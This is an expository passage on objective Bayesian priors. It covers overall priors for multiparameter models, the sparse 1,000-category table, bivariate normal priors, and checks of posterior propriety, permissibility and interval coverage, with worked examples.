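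The analyst therefore needs a reason, independent of the data, for singling out one hypothesis. There is such a reason for "all the turtles have the trait" if the trait may be a feature of the whole population, but not for "exactly one lacks it". Choosing the question after seeing the sample would let the analyst give a high probability to almost any hypothesis that the sample doesn't rule out. A decision that depends on several quantities would also require combining their reference posteriors in one calculation, which the analyst cannot do.

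## Finding one prior for all the parameters of a model

Separate reference priors fail when one calculation needs several quantities at once. In *Overall Objective Priors*, Berger and colleagues look for a single prior. Their main example is a table with 1,000 categories and three observations, two in category 240 and one in category 876. Let $\theta_i$ be the long-run share of category $i$, $x_i$ its count and $n$ the number of observations. If $\theta_i$ is the quantity of interest, its reference posterior is Beta$(x_i+\tfrac12,\,n-x_i+\tfrac12)$, with mean $(x_i+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$. This gives 0.625 for category 240, 0.375 for category 876 and 0.125 for each of the 998 empty categories. Each mean is also the probability that the next observation falls in that category, so the thousand means should add up to 1, but they add up to about 126.

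Analysts may want a single prior for prediction or for decisions that depend on several parameters. They may also be interested in an unusual function of the parameters for which nobody has derived a reference prior, or lack the computing time to run a separate simulation for every parameter. A single prior is also easier to explain to non-specialists. In *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun*, Rousseau (2015) objects on principle to changing the prior with the parameter of interest, which she finds disturbing. She would ideally have one prior and several loss functions, which measure how bad each possible error is.

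The multivariate Jeffreys prior is a candidate because it does not depend on which parameter is of interest. For $m$ categories it is proportional to $\prod_i\theta_i^{-1/2}$, which adds half an observation to each category. In the sparse table the posterior means become $2.5/503$ for category 240 and $1.5/503$ for category 876. Their total is only $4/503$, or about 0.008, although these two categories contain all the data, because the prior has the weight of 500 observations and there are only three real ones. A flat prior is worse because it adds a whole observation to each category. Adding nothing gives an improper posterior if any category is empty.

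### When all the parameters share a reference prior

Sometimes the reference prior is the same whichever parameter is of interest, and Berger and colleagues then recommend using it for everything. They give a condition that guarantees this. The Fisher information matrix must be diagonal, and each diagonal entry must split into a function of its own parameter and a function of the others:

$$I(\theta)=\mathrm{diag}\big(f_1(\theta_1)\,g_1(\theta_{-1}),\;\dots,\;f_k(\theta_k)\,g_k(\theta_{-k})\big),$$

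where $\theta_{-i}$ stands for all the parameters except $\theta_i$. The reference prior for any parameter, with any ranking of the rest, is then

$$\pi(\theta)\;\propto\;\prod_{i=1}^{k} f_i(\theta_i)^{1/2} .$$

Suppose a seed germinates with probability $\theta_1$, and a seedling survives with probability $\theta_2$. The Fisher information matrix for one seed is diagonal, with entries $1/[\theta_1(1-\theta_1)]$ and $\theta_1/[\theta_2(1-\theta_2)]$. The second entry contains the factor $\theta_1$ only because more germination means more seedlings to observe. The reference prior drops this factor, which gives independent Beta(1/2, 1/2) priors for the two probabilities. The multivariate Jeffreys prior keeps it and so puts more weight on high germination rates.

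The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since location and scale parameters share the prior $1/\sigma$ even when the Fisher matrix is not diagonal. But a common prior may not be right for other functions of the parameters. For example, the ratio $\mu/\sigma$ needs a different prior.

Ordered categories, such as school grades, also satisfy the condition if we describe them by the probability $\xi_j$ that an observation falls in category $j$, given that it falls in $j$ or a later category. Each $\xi_j$ then gets an independent Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior. Datta and Liseo (2015), in *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun*, ask whether this prior is still sensible when there are many categories. It is not sensible for the sparse table, because it gives each category, on average, half of the probability left over from the earlier ones. Category 240 therefore has a prior mean of $2^{-240}$,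 and even after two of the three observations fall in it, its posterior mean is only about $10^{-14}$.

Mendoza and Gutiérrez-Peña (2015), in *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun*, object that the common prior is "not really a method", because the problem disappears when such a prior exists. They would prefer general results that identify the models that have one.

### Minimising the distance to the separate posteriors

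If there is no common prior, the analyst can look for the prior whose posteriors come closest, on average, to the separate reference posteriors. Berger and colleagues take a family of joint priors indexed by a number $a$ and minimise

$$d(a)=\sum_i w_i\int \kappa\{\pi_a(\theta_i\mid x)\mid\pi_i(\theta_i\mid x)\}\;p_i(x)\,dx .$$

Here $\pi_i(\theta_i\mid x)$ is the reference posterior for $\theta_i$, $\pi_a(\theta_i\mid x)$ is the posterior from the candidate prior, and $\kappa$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. The average is over data $x$ from $p_i(x)$, the predictive distribution under the reference prior for $\theta_i$. The weights $w_i$ are larger for more important quantities.

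For the table, the natural family is the symmetric Dirichlet distribution, with density proportional to $\prod_i\theta_i^{a-1}$, which adds $a$ to every count. Berger and colleagues calculated $d(a)$ for tables with 10 to 1,000 categories and samples of 5 to 500, and the minimum was always near $a=0.8/m$. They round this to $1/m$, which gives the prior the total weight of one observation. With two categories, this prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2).

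In the sparse table, adding $1/1000$ to each category gives posterior means of $2.001/4$ and $1.001/4$, or about 0.50 and 0.25. The 998 empty categories share the remaining probability of about 0.25.

These answers are sensible but not close to the separate reference posteriors. An empty category now has a posterior mean of 0.00025, compared with 0.125 under its own reference posterior. No joint prior can match the separate means, because the thousand of them add up to 126 instead of 1. The average over data is also odd, because with three observations the reference prior for a single category gives it a 31% chance of containing all three, and $d(a)$ uses this figure for every category, although only one can contain them all. The argument for $1/m$ therefore rests more on its results than on the criterion behind it.

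The method can also handle more quantities than the model has parameters. Berger and colleagues apply it to the normal mean $\mu$, the standard deviation $\sigma$ and their ratio together, with candidates of the form $\sigma^{-a}$. Because the reference priors are improper, $d(a)$ is infinite, so Berger and colleagues work on bounded ranges. As they widen the ranges, the best $a$ falls from 1.139 to 1.077 to 1.016, and they settle on $1/\sigma$. With two simulated readings, the resulting posterior for the ratio is already close to its reference posterior, and beyond four readings they could see no difference on a graph. However, $1/\sigma$ brings back the marginalisation paradox for the ratio.

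Mendoza and Gutiérrez-Peña find this example disappointing. Two of the three quantities already have $1/\sigma$ as their reference prior, and the family $\sigma^{-a}$ does not contain the reference prior for the ratio, so the outcome was nearly inevitable. They suggest the wider family $(2\sigma^2+\mu^2)^{-a_1}\sigma^{-a_2}$, which contains the reference priors for all three. Berger and colleagues concede the point in their reply and say that the wider family might have given a different result, but that the computation would have been much harder.

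### Moving the problem up a level

The hierarchical method follows advice from the British statistician I. J. Good. Instead of fixing $a$, the analyst treats it as unknown and finds a reference prior for it. The steps are:

1. Choose a family of proper priors $\pi(\theta\mid a)$ that suits the structure of the problem.
2. Average the likelihood over $\theta$, which leaves a model $p(x\mid a)$ with one parameter.
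3. Derive the reference prior $\pi(a)$ for that model.
4. Use $\int\pi(\theta\mid a)\,\pi(a)\,da$ as the overall prior for $\theta$.

A parameter like $a$, which governs the prior of other parameters, is called a hyperparameter. For the sparse table, with the Dirichlet family again, the averaged likelihood is

$$p(x\mid a)\;\propto\;\frac{a(a+1)}{(ma+1)(ma+2)} .$$

It peaks near $a=\sqrt2/m$, or 0.0014, and then levels off at a small positive value instead of falling to zero. An improper prior with too much mass at large $a$ would therefore give an improper posterior. Berger and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the reference prior for $a$ is proper. For large sparse tables they approximate it by

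$$\pi(a)\;\approx\;\frac{n}{2m}\,a^{-1/2}\left(a+\frac nm\right)^{-3/2},$$

which puts half its mass below $n/(3m)$. In the sparse table that is 0.001, the value that the distance method also recommends.

In the limit of many categories, averaging over $a$ gives posterior means of about 0.42 and 0.21 for the two occupied categories. A quicker method is to fix $a$ at the value that maximizes the averaged likelihood.

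| Prior | Category 240 | Category 876 | The 998 empty categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.995 |
| Jeffreys | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.992 |
| Add 1/1000 to each | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Hierarchical, $a$ fixed at the peak | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Hierarchical, averaged over $a$ | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Unlike $1/m$, the hierarchical prior adapts to the pattern of the counts. When there are very many categories, the posterior for $a$ depends on the data only through the number of occupied categories. Suppose the three observations had fallen in three different categories, as we would expect if the probability were spread widely. The hierarchical prior would then give the occupied categories only about a quarter of the total probability, while $1/m$ would still give them three quarters. Sivaganesan (2015), in *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun*, suspected such an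 adaptive effect and asked how to choose between the two priors. An analyst who doesn't know in advance how concentrated the probability is has good reason to prefer the hierarchical prior.

This takes little computation, since the analyst draws $a$ from a one-dimensional posterior and then the shares from a Dirichlet distribution. Fixing $a$ is riskier, because the averaged likelihood keeps rising with $a$ and has no peak if every count is one. Berger and colleagues therefore advise fixing $a$ at the peak of its posterior, but this fails when only one category is occupied. Mendoza and Gutiérrez-Peña object to fixing $a$ at all, because the prior then depends on the data. The multinomial model, which covers such tables, is also a test case for approximating priors with neural networks.

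### The bivariate normal model and the averaging of priors

The bivariate normal model describes two correlated measurements, such as height and weight, with two means, two standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and a correlation $\rho$. Different functions of these five parameters can have different reference priors, so Berger and Sun (2008), in *Objective priors for the bivariate normal model*, looked for one prior that does reasonably well for all these functions. They studied 21 quantities and compared nine priors in theory and eight by simulation with samples of three, the smallest possible size. For each prior and quantity, they checked how often a one-sided 95% credible interval contained the true value.

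Two of the contenders were right-Haar priors, which come from the symmetries of the model. The bivariate normal has more than one, including

$$\pi_1\propto\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2(1-\rho^2)},\qquad \pi_2\propto\frac{1}{\sigma_2^2(1-\rho^2)} .$$

The limits from $\pi_1$ are exactly right for the first mean, for $\sigma_1$ and for $\rho$, but they are bad for $\sigma_2$ and for the ratio $\sigma_2/\sigma_1$. The multivariate Jeffreys prior is bad for $\rho$ and for the ratio. Only two priors avoided a serious failure on every quantity except the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, for which no prior did well. One was

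$$\pi\;\propto\;\frac{1}{\sigma_1\sigma_2(1-\rho^2)},$$

and the other was the same function times $\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$. Their results were almost identical, so Berger and Sun recommend the simpler one for general use.

The comparison also showed that two standards for choosing a prior conflict. For the correlation, $\pi_1$ gives exact limits but produces a marginalisation paradox, while the recommended prior avoids the paradox but gives only approximate limits. Berger and Sun know of no way to decide between the two standards.

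The recommended prior is the geometric average of $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the square root of their product. The arithmetic average, half their sum, turned out worse than either prior alone. This may be because the sum puts extra weight on any pair of very unequal standard deviations. The prior $\pi_1$ equals the recommended prior times $\sigma_2/\sigma_1$, which puts extra weight on small values of $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$, and $\pi_2$ equals the recommended prior times $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$, which puts extra weight on large ones. Multiplying the priors cancels these two factors, but adding the priors does not.

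The arithmetic average also depends on the units. An improper prior has no natural scale, so its weight in a sum is arbitrary. If we record the first measurement in millimetres instead of metres, $\sigma_1$ becomes 1,000 times larger and $1/\sigma_1^2$ a million times smaller relative to $1/\sigma_2^2$. In a geometric average, a change of units only multiplies the whole prior by a constant, which cancels in Bayes' theorem. The geometric average is also the single prior $\eta$ that minimises the average of $\int\eta\log(\eta/\pi_i)\,d\theta$ over the individual priors $\pi_i$. This is a Kullback-Leibler divergence with the expectation taken under $\eta$. Datta and Liseo add a useful lemma: if each individual prior gives a proper posterior, so does their geometric average. With $L$ for the likelihood and $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, Hölder's inequality gives

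$$\int\mu^{\alpha}\nu^{1-\alpha}L\,d\theta\;\le\;\left(\int\mu L\,d\theta\right)^{\alpha}\left(\int\nu L\,d\theta\right)^{1-\alpha},$$

so if the integrals for $\mu$ and $\nu$ are finite, the integral for their average is finite too.

Berger and colleagues also tried the hierarchical method here. The two right-Haar priors belong to a continuous family indexed by an angle, and averaging uniformly over the angle gives the poor arithmetic average again. Choosing the angle from the data worked even worse. These priors are improper, and the hierarchical method needs a family of proper ones.

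A common reference prior can mislead in this model as well. If the five parameters are written in an unusual way, they all share the reference prior $\pi_1$, which is bad for the second mean. Berger and colleagues conclude that the parameters must be natural ones. Mendoza and Gutiérrez-Peña call the result disquieting, because the second mean is itself one of the five parameters. A reference prior can thus be poor for its own quantity of interest if the other parameters are badly chosen.

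### The published discussion

The discussants welcomed the aim but doubted that the paper offered a procedure. Mendoza and Gutiérrez-Peña described it as "more of a brainstorming than a systematic treatment", because the distance and hierarchical methods both depend on a family of priors that the analyst picks. Berger and colleagues handled the many means in Stein's example by letting each vary around zero with an unknown spread. Sivaganesan pointed out that the estimates would shrink towards whatever centre the analyst chose, and asked what justified zero.

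Datta and Liseo prefer the hierarchical method, because the distance method gives a different prior for each list of quantities and so isn't really an overall method. For the sparse table, with three observations and about 1,000 parameters, they think it is hopeless to look for a good automatic prior and that some outside guidance, such as the choice of the Dirichlet family, is unavoidable. The table of posterior means above supports this view. The two methods give similar answers largely because both start from that family.

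Rousseau asks what it means for a prior to be "well behaved" for many quantities if nobody has specified a loss function. She also notes that the distance method depends on the sample size, and proposes taking the limit of large samples, as reference priors do. In regular models, the leading term of the distance then compares the slopes of the two log priors, and the sample size drops out. Berger and colleagues liked this idea and recommended trying it first when using the distance method.

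In *Rejoinder*, Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015) agree that they were brainstorming. After years of work, they had admitted to themselves that they "were not going to find the general solution". They think the best anyone can hope for may be a prior that is reasonable for everything of interest. They recommend the common reference prior if all the natural parameters share one, and the hierarchical method if the model has a natural structure for it and the computation is feasible. Otherwise, they would try the distance method or a geometric average of the reference priors.

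Berger and colleagues have little theory for complex models. In practice, when they know a good overall prior for a component, they use it without any assurance that it suits the whole model. This can fail badly when the component sits at a higher level of a hierarchy. Berger, Sun and Song (2020), in *An objective prior for hyperparameters in normal hierarchical models*, warn against borrowing priors from non-hierarchical models in this way, although formal methods work only in simple hierarchies. Berger and colleagues give an example in their chapter on frequentism. The usual prior for a normal variance $v$ is $1/v$. If $v$ is instead the variance among several unknown means, the likelihood stays positive as $v$ goes to zero, where the prior has infinite mass, so the posterior is improper.

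## Checking that the posterior is valid and well calibrated

An analyst cannot tell from the formula of a prior such as $1/v$ whether the posterior will be proper. The analyst should therefore check that the posterior is proper, then that the prior is permissible, and then that the intervals have roughly their nominal coverage. Propriety comes first because an improper posterior has no intervals to test.

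### Is the posterior proper?

The denominator of Bayes' theorem, $\int p(x\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta$, must be finite. When the integral diverges, it usually does so at the ends of the parameter range, so the analyst checks how the likelihood times the prior behaves there.

Take $n$ normal readings with unknown mean and standard deviation and the reference prior $1/\sigma$. Averaging over the mean leaves

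$$\pi(\sigma\mid x)\;\propto\;\sigma^{-n}\,e^{-S/(2\sigma^2)},\qquad S=\sum(x_i-\bar x)^2 .$$

With one reading, $S=0$ and the posterior for $\sigma$ is the prior $1/\sigma$, which has infinite mass at both ends. With two different readings, the posterior is proper because the exponential factor keeps the mass finite near zero and $\sigma^{-2}$ keeps it finite at infinity. If rounding makes the two readings equal, the mass near zero is infinite again. These failures do not count against the prior, because Bernardo requires a proper posterior only for data sets large enough to identify the unknown parameters.

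In one two-part normal mixture, the flat and Jeffreys priors both give an improper posterior, however much data there is. Each observation comes with probability one half from a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and otherwise from one with mean 0, both with standard deviation 1. All $n$ observations may have come from the second distribution, so the likelihood never falls below $2^{-n}\prod_i \mathrm N(x_i\mid 0,1)$, however large $\theta$ is. Its integral under a flat prior is therefore infinite. The integral under the Jeffreys prior is also infinite, because that prior equals $1/2$ at $\theta=0$ and rises towards $0.71$ on either side. Berger and colleagues remark that the Jeffreys prior very rarely gives an improper posterior in models with one parameter, and that this model has no natural objective prior.

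Restricting the flat prior to a large finite range only hides the failure. With a single observation of 2 and a prior that is flat from $-L$ to $L$, the posterior is a mixture of a bell curve around 2 and a constant floor. The bell curve holds 48% of the mass when $L$ is 10, 8% when $L$ is 100 and 0.9% when $L$ is 1,000, so the conclusion depends on a bound that nobody meant to matter. Simulation may not reveal this, because a Markov chain that happens to stay near 2 for the whole run produces an ordinary-looking histogram.

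Replacing the improper prior by a vague proper one can hide the problem too, as Berger and colleagues warn in their chapter on frequentism. Return to the variance $v$ among several means, and suppose there are five of them, each measured once with error variance 1. If the squared deviations of the readings add up to 5, the likelihood is

$$(1+v)^{-2}\exp\left\{-\frac{5}{2(1+v)}\right\},$$

which is nearly level between 0 and 1. A popular proper substitute for $1/v$ is $v^{-1-\varepsilon}e^{-\varepsilon/v}$ with a small $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the posterior probability that $v$ is below 0.1 is 0.55. With $\varepsilon$ at one millionth it is 0.77, and it tends to 1 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, although the data have not changed. The prior $v^{-1/2}$, which Berger and colleagues recommend as the simplest good choice, gives 0.17 and has no constant to tune.

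### Three formal priors for one lifetime model

A formally derived prior can still fail in this way. In *Objective Bayesian inference for the Dhillon distribution*, Ramos, Achire Quispe and colleagues (2025) compared three formal priors for a model of component lifetimes in which the probability of surviving beyond time $t$ is $1/(1+\theta t^\beta)$. The Jeffreys prior and their reference prior are both $1/(\beta\theta)$. The third, Arnold Zellner's maximal data information prior, is proportional to the exponential of the expected log density, which here gives $\beta\,\theta^{1/\beta}$.

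For $1/(\beta\theta)$, they first integrate over $\theta$ and then bound the remaining function of $\beta$. The bound behaves like $\beta^{n-1}$ near zero and like $\beta^n r^\beta$ at infinity, where $r$ is the ratio of the shortest lifetime to the longest. Its integral is finite at both ends if at least two of the lifetimes differ.

Zellner's prior gives an improper posterior for every sample size. For large $\theta$ the likelihood falls like $\theta^{-n}$, so the posterior behaves like $\theta^{1/\beta-n}$, which has infinite mass whenever $\beta\le 1/(n-1)$. This range of $\beta$ shrinks as $n$ grows but is never empty.

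Ramos and colleagues add that the reference prior is the same whichever parameter is of interest, but their argument for this is faulty. They multiply the two factors of the sequential procedure without first scaling the conditional prior to total mass one, and that product is always the multivariate Jeffreys prior. With $\theta$ as the quantity of interest and $\beta$ as the nuisance parameter, the shortcut for factors that split gives

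$$\pi(\beta,\theta)\;\propto\;\frac{1}{\beta\,\theta\,\sqrt{\pi^2+3+3\log^2\theta}} ,$$

where $\pi$ under the root is the number 3.14. This prior never exceeds a constant times $1/(\beta\theta)$, so its posterior is proper for the same data sets. Such comparisons often settle the question without any new integral.

A proper posterior can still lack a finite mean. With only two lifetimes, both shorter than one unit of time, the posterior mean of $\theta$ under the prior $1/(\beta\theta)$ is infinite. With two readings from a normal distribution, the posterior for the normal mean is a $t$ distribution with one degree of freedom, which has no mean. Posterior medians and intervals are still usable in both cases.

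### Is the prior permissible?

Permissibility asks whether an improper prior behaves like the same prior cut to a large bounded range. Let $\Theta_i$ be a growing sequence of bounded ranges and $p_i(x)$ the distribution of the data that the cut prior predicts. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two posteriors is then simply minus the log of the probability that the full posterior gives to the range. The prior is permissible if the posterior is proper and, for some such sequence,

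$$\lim_{i\to\infty}\int p_i(x)\,\big[-\log \pi(\Theta_i\mid x)\big]\,dx=0 .$$

For a fixed data set, the divergence always goes to zero when the posterior is proper, because the range eventually contains all the posterior mass. The average divergence may not go to zero, because a wider range also makes more extreme data likely, and those data may always lie near the new boundary.

A flat prior fails in this way in the whole-number model that Fraser, Monette and Ng published in 1985. The data are $2\theta$, $2\theta+1$ or $\theta/2$ rounded down, with equal probability. An observation of 100 could have come from 50 by doubling, or from 200 or 201 by halving. A flat prior gives these three values equal posterior probability, so the pair 200 and 201 has posterior probability $2/3$. The same is true of the set $\{2x,2x+1\}$ for any observation $x$. But this set contains the true value only when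 the observation came from halving, which happens one time in three for every $\theta$ above 1 and never for $\theta=1$.

A bettor who relied on this posterior would lose money on average. At a posterior probability of $2/3$, a fair price for a ticket that pays 3 if $\theta$ is in the set is 2. For every true value of $\theta$ above 1, the ticket pays only a third of the time, so its buyer loses 1 per bet on average. At $\theta=1$ the average loss is larger.

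Suppose the flat prior is restricted to the numbers from 1 to $i$. When the observation is above $i/2$, the two larger candidates lie outside the range, so the restricted posterior puts all its probability on the smallest, which has probability only $1/3$ under the full posterior. The divergence is then $\log 3$. Such an observation occurs when $\theta$ exceeds $i/4$ and is doubled. As $i$ grows, the probability of this tends to $\tfrac23\times\tfrac34=\tfrac12$, and the average divergence tends to $\tfrac12\log 3$, or 0.55. Berger and colleagues give the limit as $\log 3$, which is twice the correct value for these ranges, but the flat prior is not permissible in either case because the limit is not zero.

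The prior $1/\theta$ fixes the problem. For the observation 100, the three candidates now have weights $1/50$, $1/200$ and $1/201$, so the posterior probability of the pair is 0.333, which agrees with the coverage. The cut still matters only for $\theta$ above $i/4$, and under $1/\theta$ the share of prior mass there is about $\log 4/\log i$, which slowly goes to zero.

Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié trace the failure of the flat prior to the length of $\theta$ in binary digits. The number of whole numbers doubles with each extra digit, so the total weight that a flat prior gives to each length also doubles, and the prior heavily favours long numbers. Stone's Flatland paradox (1976) has the same structure. A traveller builds a path by tossing a four-sided die, and a step opposite to the previous one erases it. After one final toss, a statistician sees the path and wants to infer what it was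 before that toss. The total weight that a flat prior gives to paths of a given length triples with each extra step. The posterior probability that the final toss erased a step is at least $3/4$ for every observed path, but the final toss erases a step at most $1/4$ of the time, whatever the earlier path.

Even the flat prior for a location parameter can fail the test. Berger and colleagues consider a single reading whose error has density $1/[t(\log t)^2]$ for $t$ above $e$. The probability of an error larger than $t$ is $1/\log t$, so one reading in ten is off by more than 22,000. When the reading lies far from the bounded range, the full posterior gives that range a tiny probability, and minus the log of that probability grows roughly like $\log t$. The average of $\log t$ under this density is infinite, so the average divergence is infinite for every range at least one unit long. Yet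 intervals from the flat prior have exactly the right coverage here. Berger and colleagues conclude that an analyst with such data may have to think about the bounds on the parameter. They suspect that two independent readings would make the flat prior permissible. They also prove that the average divergence does not increase with the sample size, so a prior that passes the check for the smallest sample that gives a proper posterior also passes for larger samples.

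### Strong and weak inconsistency

The posterior is strongly inconsistent in the examples of Fraser, Monette and Ng and of Stone. This means that some event $A$, involving both the data and the parameter, has posterior probability at least $b$ for all data but sampling probability at most $a < b$ for all parameter values. This cannot happen with a proper prior, because both probabilities have the same average over the joint distribution of the data and parameter.

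Berger and colleagues had only examples to suggest that permissibility rules out strong inconsistency. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié proved it in October 2026. For any proper prior, the posterior probability of $A$, averaged over the data that prior predicts, is an average of sampling probabilities, so it is at most $a$. The improper prior's posterior gives $A$ probability at least $b$ for every data set. The two posterior probabilities of $A$ therefore differ by at least $b-a$ on average, and no sequence of proper priors can close this gap, which is $1/3$ for the whole-number model. By a standard inequality, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the posteriors cannot shrink to zero either, so the improper prior is not permissible.

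The theorem is convenient because one sequence of ranges on which the average divergence goes to zero is enough to exclude strong inconsistency. But whether the divergence goes to zero can depend on the sequence. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié give an example with one normal observation, with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation 1, and the prior $1+e^\theta$. On the ranges from $-n$ to $n$, the exponential part of the prior has mass of about $e^n$ and the constant part only $2n$, so almost all the mass is close to the upper end. The data then typically fall near the upper end too, where truncating the prior affects the posterior, and the average divergence does not go to zero. On the ranges from $-e^{2n}$ to $n$, the constant part has mass of about $e^{2n}$ and far outweighs the exponential part. Typical data then lie far below the upper end, where the truncation makes no difference, and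 the average divergence goes to zero.

The definition requires only one successful sequence, so this prior is permissible, but it is still a bad prior. The event that $\theta$ is larger than the observation has sampling probability $1/2$ for every $\theta$. Its posterior probability is 0.504 when the observation is $-5$, 0.71 when it is 0 and 0.84 when it is 5. The posterior probability is too high for all data, but the excess shrinks to zero as the observation goes to minus infinity. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié call this weak inconsistency, meaning that the posterior probability of some event exceeds its sampling probability for every pairing of data and parameter value, but not necessarily by a fixed margin. This example shows that a permissible prior can produce weak inconsistency, which is impossible with a proper prior.

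If the true $\theta$ is near 5, a posterior probability of 0.84 for an event with frequency 0.5 is as misleading as a strong inconsistency would be. A prior that passes only on lopsided ranges therefore deserves suspicion, and the analyst should test it on ranges natural in the application. However, a failed test does not prove that the posterior misleads. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié construct a prior that has neither form of inconsistency, although no sequence of proper priors approximates it on average.

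### Do the intervals have the coverage they claim?

Let $\theta_{0.95}(x)$ be the value that the posterior places above $\theta$ with probability 0.95. Its coverage is the share of repeated experiments, with the true $\theta$ fixed, in which this limit does lie above $\theta$. In a smooth model with one parameter, almost any positive prior gives coverage that differs from 0.95 by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$. Welch and Peers showed in 1963 that the Jeffreys prior reduces the error to order $1/n$, and that a prior $\pi$ does so only if

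$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\left(\frac{\pi(\theta)}{\sqrt{I(\theta)}}\right)=0,$$

which makes it proportional to the Jeffreys prior. The reason is the arcsine argument in general form. On the scale where the Fisher information is constant, the model resembles a location model for large $n$, and in a location model a flat prior gives exact coverage.

In the example of five components with a constant failure rate, the reference prior $1/\theta$ gives exact coverage, as it does for any number of lifetimes. With a flat prior on the rate, the 95% limit lies above the true rate in 97.9% of experiments, and the 5% limit does so in 12.4%. The interval between these limits should contain the true rate in 90% of experiments but does so in only 85.5%. The two errors partly cancel in a two-sided interval, so checking one-sided limits is a more sensitive test.

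When there is no formula, simulation does the job:

1. Choose several true parameter values, including awkward ones near the edges of the range.
2. For each, simulate many data sets of the size the study will have.
3. Compute, for each data set, the posterior probability that the parameter lies below its true value.
4. Count how often this probability is below 0.05 and how often it is below 0.95. The shares should be close to 5% and 95%.

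With 10,000 data sets the standard error of a share near 95% is about 0.2 percentage points, and with 1,000 it is 0.7.

Ramos and colleagues simulated the lifetime model in this way, but with two-sided 95% intervals. With 20 lifetimes, the intervals for $\theta$ under $1/(\beta\theta)$ had coverage of about 94% in all three settings they report, whereas classical large-sample intervals had between 90.6% and 92.9%. The intervals for $\beta$ had coverage slightly below 95%, at 93.7% to 94.3%. The logarithm of a lifetime has a location parameter $-\log\theta/\beta$ and a scale parameter $\sigma=1/\beta$. In terms of these parameters, $1/(\beta\theta)$ is the prior $1/\sigma^2$, whose intervals are also too short in the normal model, which explains the shortfall for $\beta$. The prior $1/\sigma$, which becomes $1/(\beta^2\theta)$, would give exact coverage for $\beta$. The sequential procedure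 can return either prior for $\beta$, depending on whether the analyst uses bounded ranges of $\theta$ or of the location parameter.

In clinical data, the reference prior improves coverage most in small samples. Wen and Li (2026), in *Bayesian inference of risk differences for multi-group bilateral data*, study patients who receive a treatment on both eyes or both ears. In simulations with three groups of ten patients and unequal differences between the groups, 95% intervals from the reference prior had average coverage between 94.6% and 96.9%, compared with 90.2% to 92.7% for classical intervals from a normal approximation. In another set of simulations, with one common difference, the reference prior's coverage was lower, at 92.1% to 95.4%. With 100 patients per group, the methods were practically indistinguishable. Their Jeffreys prior depends on the ratios of the group sizes, and so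 on the recruitment plan, but their reference prior does not.

### The product of two positive means

With several parameters, the coverage of a quantity of interest $\phi$ depends on how the prior treats the nuisance parameters. Let $I$ be the Fisher matrix for one observation and $\nabla\phi$ the vector of slopes of $\phi$ in each parameter. The chapter by Berger and colleagues gives the condition for an error of order $1/n$ in a one-sided limit:

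$$\sum_i\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\big[\pi(\theta)\,\xi_i(\theta)\big]=0,\qquad \xi=\frac{I^{-1}\nabla\phi}{\sqrt{(\nabla\phi)^{\mathsf T} I^{-1}\nabla\phi}} .$$

Many priors can satisfy it, and each quantity of interest has its own equation.

Suppose somebody measures the two sides of a rectangular field, $a$ and $b$, each with a normal error of standard deviation 1, and wants the area $\phi=ab$. The problem is the subject of Berger and Bernardo (1989), in *Estimating a Product of Means*, and the reference prior is

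$$\pi(a,b)\;\propto\;\sqrt{a^2+b^2},\qquad a,b>0 .$$

To derive it, take the ratio $\lambda=a/b$ as the nuisance parameter. The two factors of the sequential procedure are

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{V_{\phi\phi}}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\phi\,(\lambda+1/\lambda)}},\qquad \sqrt{I_{\lambda\lambda}}=\frac{\sqrt{\phi\,(\lambda+1/\lambda)}}{2\lambda}.$$

Both split into a part for $\phi$ and a part for $\lambda$, but the shortcut gives a prior that fails the first check, because its posterior is improper. Converted back to the sides, this prior is $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}/(ab)$. Near $a=0$ it behaves like $1/a$ while the likelihood stays positive, so the integral of the likelihood times the prior diverges.

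The shortcut uses the same bounded ranges of $\lambda$ for every area. It is more natural to bound the sides, say from 0 to $L$ each, so that for a given area the ratio runs from $\phi/L^2$ to $L^2/\phi$. Over this range the integral of $\sqrt{I_{\lambda\lambda}}$ tends to the same value for every area, so normalizing no longer removes the factor $\sqrt\phi$. In the limit the prior for $\phi$ is constant, and the joint prior becomes $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$.

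The coverage condition confirms the result. Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\xi=(b,a)/\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. Multiplying $\xi$ by the reference prior gives $(b,a)$. The derivatives of $b$ with respect to $a$ and of $a$ with respect to $b$ are both zero, so their sum is zero, as the condition requires. With a flat prior, the sum is $-2ab/(a^2+b^2)^{3/2}$, which is not zero, so the condition fails.

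Suppose both sides are truly 5. Under the flat prior, the 5% posterior limit for the area is above the true area in about 3.6% of repetitions, and the 95% limit in about 93.7%, so the posterior is too low. This is because a curve of constant area bends away from the origin, so a round posterior centred on the two readings has more than half its mass on the side of smaller areas. Under the reference prior, both percentages are within about half a percentage point of their targets. If both readings are 5, the reference prior raises the posterior mean of the area from 25 to about 26, a small shift compared with the posterior standard deviation of about 7. The flat prior's error is modest with two means, but in Stein's example the same kind of curvature, over a thousand means, makes the posterior badly wrong.

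### Why improper priors leave Bayes factors arbitrary

Estimation and the comparison of hypotheses place different demands on a prior. The arbitrary constant factor $c$ in an improper prior cancels in a posterior, but not in a Bayes factor. A Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two hypotheses give to the data. If the first fixes $\theta=0$ and the second leaves it free, the Bayes factor is

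$$B_{01}=\frac{p(x\mid\theta=0)}{\int p(x\mid\theta)\,c\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta},$$

and $c$ stays in the denominator. For a single normal reading of 2 with standard deviation 1 and a flat prior, $B_{01}=0.054/c$. With $c=1$ the data appear to count strongly against $\theta=0$, and with $c=0.01$ they favour it by more than five to one. No rule says which $c$ is right.

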